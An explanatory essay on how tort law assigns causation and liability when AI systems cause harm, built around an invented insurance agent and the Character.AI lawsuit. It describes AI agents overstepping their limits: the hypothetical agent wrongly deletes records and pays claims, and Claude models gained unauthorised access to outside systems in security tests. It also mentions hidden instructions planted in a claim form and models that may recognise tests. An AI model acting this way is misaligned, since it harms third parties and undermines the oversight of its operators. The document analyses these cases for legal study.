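# Causation and responsibility for AI harms among developers, fine-tuners and deployers

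## Who stands between a trained model and the harm it does?

Liability law determines who must pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures people, damages their property or costs them money. Courts have long dealt with defective machines and careless businesses, but general-purpose AI models are harder to deal with because so many parties handle them. Such a model is a large program that has learned patterns from data and can carry out many kinds of task. The company that trains it usually offers it to others to build on. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release, and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. The report considers it uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate, partly because it is hard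 to trace a harm to any particular design choice.

In an invented case, Company A, the developer, trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Company B, the fine-tuner, trains A's model further on insurance files so that it can handle claims, and sells the result. Insurer C, the deployer, runs B's version as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. The agent pays claims it should have refused and deletes records it should have kept. Outsiders lose 10 million dollars, including policyholders whose valid claims nobody can now document and garages and clinics still waiting to be paid.

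### What each party controls and what it can see

The chain begins before A, with whoever supplies the data. A data supplier decides what goes into its own collection and can usually find out where the material came from. It does not see what else the developer mixes in or what a model learns from the mixture, and it cannot see an insurer several contracts away. Its contribution can still matter a good deal. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of biological threats, and a skew in the data can grow as later teams select and adapt models. Some legislation may cover data suppliers. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) suggests that Indian consumer law could count them as "manufacturers" alongside model developers, though this leaves open whether the law's product-liability rules suit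 an AI supply chain.

A, the developer, has the most control over the model. It chooses the data, the training method, the tests before release and the terms on which others get access. It also knows what went wrong during development and keeps much of that private. But it lacks full knowledge of how the model is used, because one model may underlie products in medicine, finance and education at once, and A cannot follow them all. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers also cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge from training, and cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a given kind of harm. The common summary that the developer knows the failure modes and the deployer knows the uses is therefore right only about failure modes that someone has already found.

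B controls the additional training and knows the insurance business, or at least the files it trained on, and it can test the model on claims. It generally cannot inspect A's training data, and it may have little more than A's documentation from which to learn which uses A intended. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point to the distance between a model designed for many purposes and the narrow purpose someone uses it for. They argue that if the maker left the intended use vague, part of the blame for a bad fit may lie with the maker.

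C decides what the agent can access, whether it can make payments and delete records, what limits apply, and whether a person checks anything before money is paid out. It also knows its own claims process better than A or B does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a firm in C's position may still not know the risks it is running. (The paper calls such a firm the "user" and keeps "deployer" for firms like B that adapt the model.) Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact, in which case nobody knew about it beforehand and could have disclosed it. This could easily be true of the insurance agent, if A's model passes A's tests, B's version passes B's,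 and the deletions start only when the agent is connected to C's record system.

Some evidence suggests that firms that only deploy AI are less alert to its risks than firms that supply it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Companies had already disclosed the type of risk involved to investors in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the system, compared with 24% where they had only deployed it. Deployers may be relying on general warnings about product defects, so the gap doesn't necessarily show ignorance. But the study also notes that providers can change a system without notifying the firms that use it, so a deployer's knowledge can become outdated.

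The user is whoever gives the system its tasks, such as a claims handler at C or a policyholder typing into C's website. Users know the facts of their own case and see the system's output, but rarely what produced it. If the system is an agent, they may not see its individual actions either. They can still be blamed for its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human supervisor who approves the last step and is blamed for it, while the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error is not.

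The victim comes last and has no control over the system. Earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues review found that the people harmed by AI incidents are often third parties, not users of the system. They have no contract with anyone in the chain and may not know it exists. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen by a criminal using an AI system. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

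### The two main legal claims

If the outsiders in the insurance case do find out and sue, they have two main routes. Both are in tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation without needing a contract.

The first is negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law recognises the harm as damage. Duty is often easy to establish, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. (Courts are more reluctant to find a duty where the loss is purely financial, so some of the claim for 10 million dollars might fail at this step, though we assume here that it does not.) The possible breach differs for each company. A may have released the model without testing whether it respects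 limits on deletion, B may have trained on files in which staff deleted records freely, and C may have handed over deletion rights without keeping a backup. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts look at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs when judging such conduct. There is little case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, and nobody yet knows how courts will define a developer's duty.

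The other route is product liability. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and in its strict form the maker's carefulness is no defence. Whether this route is open depends on where the claimant sues. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts in the United States had most often declined to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one, and state rules called strict liability often contain a good deal of negligence law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as extending strict liability to the makers of defective software and defective components, and A's model inside B's product looks very much like a component.

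Negligence and product liability differ on whether fault is required, but both require causation. The outsiders must therefore link their loss to something that A, B or C specifically did, or to a defect in what that party supplied.

### Trust judgments

C gave the agent power to delete records because it believed the agent would use that power properly. Much of that belief came from upstream. Firms that build agents on other companies' models depend on "upstream assurances about model behavior" (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Such an assurance rests on a trust judgment, which is the developer's conclusion about how much freedom people can safely give the model. The developer may publish this judgment or simply act on it.

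Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes some of its judgments about how far its models can be trusted. In February 2026 it judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible". By September it was less confident about newer configurations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against what its makers intend) as "low rather than very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August sets out the argument behind the rating, a chain of claims that includes the models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that this claim may be wrong and that models may recognise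 tests more often than the company thinks.

Informed readers can accept most of such a judgment and still dispute part of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the August document. Anthropic could veto or redact what Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing. In the other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was harsher about the monitoring in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic noticed that some 141,000 test runs had unintended access to the internet only after events at another laboratory prompted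 it to look, and he doubts that it would notice a misbehaving model.

In the insurance case, C must decide whether to trust an agent to delete claims files, and a rating of catastrophic risk would not help with that narrower judgment. Suppose A announces that its model reliably stays within whatever limits an operator sets. B relies on the announcement, and C relaxes its checks because of it, but it turns out to be false because A tested the model too little.

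Liability is supposed to make A pay for overstating the model's safety. If customers give the model too much freedom as a result, and A must pay damages for the harm, then A has a financial reason to test properly and describe the results honestly before it sells anything. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the threat of judgments and costly settlements to influence developers in this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the underlying economic principle from Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law: whoever bears a loss invests in preventing it. Where several parties could each reduce the harm, one that is shielded from liability may do too little. A's incentive therefore depends on A expecting to pay, which is less certain when B and C could also be held liable.

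### Many hands, and three kinds of gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions when many officials contribute in many ways. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever sits at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation as a whole. He proposed instead to judge each official by whether they contributed to the outcome (a causal criterion) and whether they did so willingly and knowingly (a volitional criterion). Each criterion has its own excuses, and an AI company can easily use both kinds. "Another company changed our model" is a causal excuse, and "we could not have known" is a volitional one.

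Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, recount the four levels at which she found it. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions. Separate groups write separate modules, often on top of outsiders' code. Finished systems depend on other systems, and hardware can fail in ways that look like software faults. In Nissenbaum's words, the most visible causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". At C, the visible cause is an agent deleting files, but the decision that made the deletion likely may have been B's choice of training examples a year earlier. Reusing trained models complicates the problem further, because many people have already contributed to the component that B buys from A.

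Responsibility was also hard to assign in a real case with fewer parties than the insurance example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they were running without the safeguards that released models carry. One could reasonably attribute the incidents to the partner's setup, the developer's supervision of it, or the models' behaviour once they were online.

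Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that people are too quick to conclude from joint action that no individual is responsible. Cooper and colleagues likewise regard tracing a harm through a reused model as a technical problem that people can address. That seems right, but a claimant needs an answer by the trial date and at a price she can afford.

Writers often speak of a "responsibility gap" when a harm goes unanswered, and the phrase covers three situations that call for different remedies.

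A fault gap arises when A, B and C all took reasonable care and the agent still erred in a way none of them could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's suggestion that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Some philosophers hold that nobody is responsible for what machines that learn do. In a fault gap, a negligence claim fails, but a product-liability claim might succeed if a court finds the model defective, so the size of the gap depends partly on which claim the law allows.

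In a proof gap, somebody was careless but outsiders cannot show who. A has the training records, B the fine-tuning data and C the agent's logs. Companies disclose little of this evidence voluntarily. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, the companies reported 33, under 2%, in their securities filings. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but to the authorities, not the public. Even a company that has the records can miss an incident. Anthropic's first search of its own test transcripts missed one of the four incidents, which was discovered only while staff were assembling files for METR. In a report that Mozilla commissioned and published in 2025, the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila treats the problem of many hands in AI as largely a proof gap, and proposes combining fault-based liability with better access to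 evidence and a lighter burden of proof for claimants.

In a payment gap, the outsiders win in court but don't recover their full losses. Firms that adapt models are often smaller than the firms that train them, as Reed and colleagues note, and a court cannot collect more than a defendant has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it is too poor, too distant or too anonymous to pay. If B alone is liable for the 10 million dollars in losses, and has 1 million dollars and no insurance, the policyholders, garages and clinics bear the other 9 million.

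## What does it take for one of several parties to have caused a harm?

The agent deleted the records, but a court will look for a cause in what people and companies did. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, describes such harm as mediated by AI and says the main difficulty for tort law is that causation is spread across several human parties. The outsiders in the insurance case will need more than evidence that carelessness like A's, B's or C's generally leads to such losses, because their claim concerns one particular loss.

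### The but-for test

Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They apply it to the faulty part of the conduct. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, gives the example of a steam locomotive that runs without a spark-catching device and starts a fire. If the fault was leaving off the device, the claimant must show that the device would have prevented the fire, not just that there would have been no fire without the locomotive. Similarly, there would have been no agent and no loss without A's model, but if that were enough, A would be a cause of everything anyone does with its model. The proper comparison is with what would have happened if A had released the same model, soundly trained.

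Suppose A's flawed training left the model inclined to ignore limits on deletion, and B's flawed data taught it to delete files freely. (C's decision to hand over deletion rights without a backup can stay fixed for the moment.)

Perhaps the agent destroyed the records only because it had both flaws. If either company had done its work properly, the records would have survived. Each flaw is then a but-for cause of the whole $10 million loss, not just half of it.

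Or perhaps either flaw alone would have been enough to destroy the records. A can then show that B's data would have destroyed them anyway, and B can show the same about A's training. Neither is a but-for cause, so the outsiders lose, although they would have won if only one company had been careless. Lawyers call such a harm overdetermined. Their standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either fire would have burned down alone.

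American courts generally avoid that result by dropping the but-for test in such cases and asking the jury whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Fischer objects that courts have never usefully defined the phrase, so jurors decide by common sense without much guidance.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a more exact fix in 1959. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed it into what he named the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, states the test most fully. A condition contributed to a result if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, criticise the account but call Wright's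 work the most successful and influential in its area.

To apply the test to A, one lists actual conditions that were together enough to destroy the records, leaving out B's flaw. One such list is A's flawed training, C's grant of deletion rights and the missing backup. Without A's flaw, the remaining conditions are not enough, so A's flaw is a cause. If B's flawed data replaces A's training in the list, the same reasoning makes B's flaw a cause too. If the loss required both flaws, every sufficient list would contain both, and the test would give the same answer as the but-for test.

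Wright's version also covers contributions that are too small to do anything alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, twenty-six mills each put a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a property downstream useless. No single mill's discharge was enough to do this, and apparently none was necessary either. But some groups of mills discharged only just enough sewage to cause the harm, so each mill in such a group was necessary for that group's discharge to be enough. As every mill belongs to some such group, all twenty-six were causes. Hart and Honoré seem to have missed this because they assumed that a cause must be either necessary or sufficient by itself. By the same reasoning, dozens of data suppliers who each passed A a few bad files would all count as causes.

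Critics of the test have focused on the word "sufficient". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses an example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern replies that the poison and the drinking guarantee her death either way, and that if one may add that condition, it is unclear where to stop, since one could also add that Pamela had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote. He thinks a proper definition of sufficiency would need equations.

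B might not be liable even if it was clearly a cause of the harm. Suppose A took every reasonable care but its model was still flawed, while B carelessly introduced a flaw of its own, and either flaw alone would have caused the harm. According to Wright, courts generally excuse a defendant who proves that something innocent would have produced the same injury. Fischer reads the modern American cases as not excusing such a defendant. Wright treats this as a question of how far responsibility should extend, separate from whether B caused the harm.

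### Variables, equations and contingencies

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines causation relative to a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations describing a situation, not an AI model. In the insurance case, let a = 1 if A's training was flawed and 0 if it was sound, define b the same way for B's data, and let L = 1 if the records are lost. If either flaw is enough to cause the loss, L = max(a, b). If the loss requires both, L = min(a, b). The equations run in one direction only. Setting a to 0 may change L, but restoring the records would not repair A's training.

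In plain words, a fact is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the harm both really occurred.
2. There is a contingency, meaning a setting of some other variables, under which changing the fact would remove the harm. If the fact stays as it was, the harm must still occur under that contingency, even after one puts any of the other variables back to their actual values.
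3. The fact contains nothing superfluous. (Otherwise "A trained the model badly and repainted its office" could be a cause.)

In the case where either flaw is enough and both were present, a = 1, b = 1 and L = 1. Under the contingency b = 0, the records are lost if a = 1 and safe if a = 0, so A's flaw is a cause. By the same argument, B's flaw is also a cause.

The second half of condition 2 deals with harms that one party was about to cause when another got there first. Suppose B's flaw made the agent delete the records at noon, and A's flaw would have made it delete them at midnight. The causal model now needs two more variables, n for a deletion at noon and m for a deletion at midnight, with these equations:

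- n = b
- m = 1 only if a = 1 and n = 0, since at midnight there must be records left to delete
- L = max(n, m)

The actual values are n = 1 and m = 0. B's flaw is a cause because the loss depends on b when a is set to 0. To test A's flaw, we set b to 0, and the loss then depends on a. But if we also reset m to its actual value of 0, the records survive even though A's flaw is present. A's flaw therefore fails the test, which is surely the right result.

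Without n and m in the causal model, the two flaws would look exactly alike. Halpern concludes that to argue that one party's act caused the harm and another's did not, a litigant needs some fact that would have been different had the other act caused it, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body. In the insurance case, a timestamp on the deletion might be such a fact. If both flaws act through the same numbers inside one AI model, there may be no such fact, though experimenters can sometimes find out more by rerunning altered versions of the model.

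The Halpern–Pearl definition has changed several times. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. If either flaw would have been enough, neither is a cause by itself; the two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". If the loss required both flaws, each is a cause. Halpern considers this distinction an advantage of the definition. The change in wording would help a lawyer for A little, since A is still involved under both versions. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, notes dozens of papers trying to improve on them, and compares twelve formal alternatives.

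### Degrees of responsibility

All these tests determine only whether a party is a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* also defines a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for a party that is not a cause and 1/(k + 1) for one that is, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party alone.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of them had voted the other way, the count would have been 6 to 5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So k = 5, and each of the eleven has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the real count was 6 to 5, each majority vote was already decisive, so k = 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1, while the five on the losing side have 0.

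The number for A, B and C depends on how their faults combined. In this example, C's fault was granting deletion rights without a backup, and all three faults were present.

| What the loss required | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C's fault and at least one of A's and B's | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Any two of the three faults | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one of the three faults | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

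The second row is perhaps the most realistic. A backup would have saved the records whatever the agent did, so the loss depends directly on C's fault. It depends on A's fault only after one change, which is correcting B's data.

These numbers are not shares of the loss. They add up to 3 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, so a court that wants to divide 10 million dollars needs other rules. Halpern himself calls the formula naive. It ignores the size of a contribution, so a voter who controls one vote can score 1/2 even when another voter controls a thousand and may split them. He mentions several alternatives, including weights for each party and a score that halves with each further change. Experiments suggest that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, though they also seem to consider how many different changes to the situation would have made a person's act decisive.

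Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a party believed before it acted. A party's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

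Suppose that when A released the model, it believed there was an 80% chance that the model's flaw would do no damage, a 10% chance that a loss would depend directly on the flaw, and a 10% chance that the flaw would cause a loss alongside another flaw that was sufficient by itself. A's degree of blame is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.15. If A had never tested the model and sincerely believed it was sound, its degree of blame would be 0. A rule based on actual beliefs would therefore reward developers for not testing. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court can instead use the beliefs a party should have had, as when a doctor overlooks a well-documented side effect. For a developer, the court would ask what competent testing would have revealed.

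### Causing harm by doing nothing

Many of the faults in the insurance case are omissions. A did not test whether the model stayed within limits, and C made no backup. Every test above can treat an omission as a cause, but proving that it was one takes more guesswork. In Fischer's example, a locomotive lacks a device to stop sparks. A claimant who sues over the missing device must show that a spark reached the plant that first caught fire, that the spark lit it, and that the device would have stopped the spark. A claimant who sues the locomotive's maker for failing to warn the railway must also show that the railway would have read the warning and fitted the device. Wright doubts that omissions require more guesswork, because a fair comparison with a positive act often raises just as many hypothetical questions.

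Courts sometimes reject long causal chains of this kind. In *Zepik v. Tidewater Midwest* (1988), an injured person sued a manufacturer for not reporting a product defect to the American consumer-safety regulator. The claimant had to show that the report would have given the regulator new information, that the regulator would have found a defect and acted in time, and that its action would have prevented the accident. The court found this chain too speculative. Anyone who sues an AI developer for failing to report an earlier incident may well face the same objection.

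Two omissions can also overdetermine a harm. Suppose B should have installed a filter that writes an alert in a log whenever the agent deletes many files, and C should have read the log. B installed no filter and C never opened the log. B argues that nobody would have seen the alert, C argues that there was no alert to see, and neither omission is a but-for cause. (Had the filter blocked deletions by itself, and had the log also shown them without it, either precaution would have saved the records and each omission would be a but-for cause.)

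The closest decided cases concern unread warnings and unused brakes. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a firm rented out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. Alabama's highest court held that the firm's negligence had not caused the accident. Wright defends this result on the ground that a safeguard starts to work only when somebody tries to use it, so the defect made no difference here. By that reasoning, C's failure to read the log is a cause and B's missing filter is not, unless C stopped reading the log because it knew there was no filter.

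Fischer shows that Wright's argument can be reversed, because if the car had no working brakes, the driver's failure to use them never mattered. He also cites Hart and Honoré's example of two people who must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire. Neither does, and most people would call both omissions causes. Wright replies that the switches work independently, whereas brakes do nothing until someone presses the pedal. This does distinguish the examples, but it is hard to see why a firm that failed to provide a safeguard should be excused because the safeguard would work only after someone else acted.

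American courts have also been inconsistent. Some excuse a manufacturer whenever the user would not have read a warning, while others presume that the user would have read and followed it. A few require only that the sale of the product caused the harm, which would nearly always be true of A.

Counting omissions as causes also increases the number of parties that could have caused a harm. Halpern describes a hospital with a hundred doctors in which a patient stays ill because his own doctor forgot to treat him. Any of the other ninety-nine could also have treated him, so unless we restrict which omissions count, their inaction was a cause too. Similarly, A, B, C, the company that hosts the agent and any outside auditor could all have insisted on a backup. Tort law limits the candidates to those who had a duty to act.

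### Who chooses the causal model?

Halpern excludes the ninety-nine doctors in either of two ways. The first leaves them out of the causal model, since something without a variable can't be a cause. The second keeps them in but ranks situations from more to less normal, and counts only contingencies at least as normal as what happened. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them, so a contingency in which one of the ninety-nine treats another doctor's patient doesn't count. Both methods depend on the judgment of whoever builds the model.

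The choice of variables can change who counts as a cause. In one of Halpern's examples, two factories discharge 15 and 13 units of waste, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. The smaller polluter is not a cause if the larger could only have discharged everything or nothing, but it is a cause if the larger could have discharged 4 units, because the smaller polluter's 13 units would then have made the difference. Wright's test, which lets one describe the larger discharge as "at least" a certain size, would count the smaller polluter as a cause either way. If A and B had supplied bad training examples in those proportions, B's status as a cause could depend on whether A could remove its examples one at a time or had to accept or reject the whole collection.

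An expert hired by B could exploit this freedom further. In the earlier case where either flaw is enough, the expert could add one variable for the event that B's flaw acts without A's. In the resulting causal model, A's flaw is a cause and B's is not even part of one, under all three versions of the definition that Halpern compares. He defends this result because including only that variable shows an interest in whether A's flaw was involved and in nothing else about how the loss came about. But A's expert could instead add a variable for A's flaw acting without B's, and blame B. The judge would then have to decide which description was fairer.

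Another of Halpern's examples shows that judgments of normality are also unavoidable. An assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim lives. The equations have the same form as when either A's flaw or B's would destroy the records, so equations alone can't explain why most people would treat this case differently and deny that the antidote saved anyone. Halpern accepts that someone free to choose what counts as normal could defeat any causal claim.

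He suggests that statutes, contracts and the standard of the reasonable person can limit the choice. That works for seat belts, which must meet legal standards of strength. It works less well for A, because nobody can yet say with confidence how much testing a reasonable developer would do. B's contract with C may be a better guide, if it specifies who must keep backups.

These disputes matter least when every party's fault was necessary for the loss, which Halpern considers arguably the most common kind of case. He proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition, and it is also a cause under Wright's test. If the records were lost only because A trained badly, B used bad data and C kept no backup, each party is a full cause of the 10 million dollar loss, even though the other two were also at fault. It is therefore a mistake to ask which one of them caused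 it.

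## When does a later party's act let the developer off?

If every party whose fault was necessary counts as a cause, a single harm can have dozens of causes, and courts do not make all of them pay. They apply a second test, proximate cause, which excludes a party whose link to the harm is too remote or too hard to foresee. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists what can break the link: another person's act, a natural event, an unexpected kind of risk, or enough time or distance. Lawyers call a person's later act a superseding cause when it breaks the link. This gives A, the developer in the insurance case, an obvious defence. A can admit that its model was flawed and still argue that B's or C's later act ends its liability.

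### Foreseeable acts and extraordinary ones

Two decisions by New York's highest court show how the test works. In *Ventricelli v. Kinney System Rent A Car* (1978), a rental firm supplied a car whose boot lid would not stay shut. The customer had parked and was trying to close it when another car lurched forward and hit him. The court held that the firm was not liable because it could not have foreseen the other driver's negligence, even though the customer would not have been standing there if the lid had worked. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor failed to put a proper barrier around a roadside excavation. A motorist who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into the site, and boiling enamel from a kettle burned a worker there. Although nobody could have predicted the seizure or the enamel burns, the contractor was liable because barriers exist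 to stop cars from hitting workers.

A court looks at what made the first party's conduct careless. If that party should have guarded against the kind of act that followed, it usually remains liable, even if the later actor was careless or broke the law. If the later act was extraordinary, or had little to do with the original fault, it may be a superseding cause. Choi adds that exactly how the injury happened doesn't matter as long as the defendant should have foreseen its general nature.

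C's carelessness is therefore a weak defence for A. Firms often give software more access than it needs and neglect their backups, and a model that ignores limits is dangerous mainly because customers rely on those limits. If A also announced that its model reliably stays within its limits, C's relaxed checks were a natural result of that announcement.

A criminal might instead hide instructions in a claim form and trick the agent into deleting files. Choi notes that courts have sometimes found hijackers reasonably foreseeable, so this would not necessarily help A either. He considers A's argument stronger if a third party retrained the model and it then behaved substantially differently. If A's model stayed within its limits and training on B's data made it stop doing so, A has a good case, though the law has separate thresholds for modified products. Choi finds the argument that the model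 itself was an intervening actor much less persuasive.

Courts can also consider foreseeability earlier, when they decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Choi points out that a finding of "no duty" rules out a whole category of claims, whereas proximate cause usually depends on the facts of one case. A developer would therefore gain far more from a no-duty ruling. Some courts might find no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have had in mind when the model was released. The law also generally imposes no duty to stop third parties from doing harm, with exceptions, including for a defendant who actively increased the danger.

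### Is a general-purpose model a component?

Product liability has a special rule for companies in A's position. It appears in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that many courts follow. A component's supplier is liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
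2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the supplier of a sound component is not liable, however badly someone else used it. Without this rule, a valve maker would have to check the design of every machine that contains its valves, even though its customers understand those machines better.

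Other companies build products around A's model, as they might around a valve. A valve has a rated pressure, but it is harder to say what a general-purpose model must withstand before it counts as sound. If A's training left the model inclined to ignore limits on deletion, the outsiders can plausibly call the component defective, because that would be a fault in almost any agent. But suppose the model obeys limits and tends to remove files that look like duplicates. This may be harmless in most products and disastrous in C's record system, where nearly identical files can belong to different claims. The model might then be a sound component in a badly designed product, in which case A would be liable only if it had substantially participated in integrating the model.

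A chose the training that gave its model its tendencies, so comparing the model to a raw material is weak, though A might prefer that comparison. Under the Restatement, raw materials such as sand and gravel can be contaminated but can hardly be badly designed.

It is also unclear how much help counts as substantial participation. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a Florida federal court held that designing seats together with a car maker did not by itself make the seat maker a substantial participant in integrating them into the car. The court reasoned that most components are designed to work inside some finished product. By that standard, A could probably publish documentation and offer a standard fine-tuning service without becoming responsible for B's product. A would take more risk if its engineers chose B's training data or connected the agent to C's records. The rule could therefore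 discourage a developer from giving help that would make integration safer.

Botero Arcila applies the doctrine to AI in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025). She proposes that courts consider the parties' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context of deployment, whether suppliers should foresee specific uses and risks, and how far each party participated in the harm. In the insurance case these factors conflict. A knows most about the model, and if A trained it better, every customer would be protected. But C knows its own records and could have backed them up cheaply. The factors seem better suited to deciding who should have taken which precaution than to choosing a single responsible party.

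### Google and the Character.AI case

An American judge has applied the component rule to Google, which was accused of contributing the technology underlying another company's chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

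The court first reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology like LaMDA's, which Google had made public. It compared this to an earlier case in which makers of generic drugs copied other companies' labels, which did not make those companies component suppliers. But Garcia alleged that the model underneath the app "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialised processors. The court accepted that this level of involvement could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app.

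That last step is the least convincing. Processors let a model run, but they do not determine how a company turns it into a companion for teenagers. If supplying processors were enough, many cloud providers would be responsible for their customers' chatbots. Google denied the factual basis of the claim, and a spokesperson said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

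Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, a claim that does not depend on the component rule. She needed to show that Google actually knew of the app maker's wrongdoing, not just that it should have known, and that it gave substantial help. The court relied on allegations that Google employees had researched the dangers of its models and that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. It also noted that Google tailored its services to the app maker's needs, whereas Twitter offers the same services to everyone. A developer's internal safety research can therefore be used as evidence against it, and a developer that never investigated would be safer from this particular claim.

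The court's ruling on duty shows how broadly a judge can define a foreseeable risk. Florida law does not ordinarily require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, and nobody claimed that the companies had. But a duty also arises when someone creates a general, foreseeable risk that they can control, and the court found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that releasing the app created such a risk. It also allowed the product-liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas its characters expressed.

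No court has decided whether Google's contribution caused the death. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The 2025 order ruled only on allegations, so it does not establish that Google supplied a defective component, though other judges may find it persuasive.

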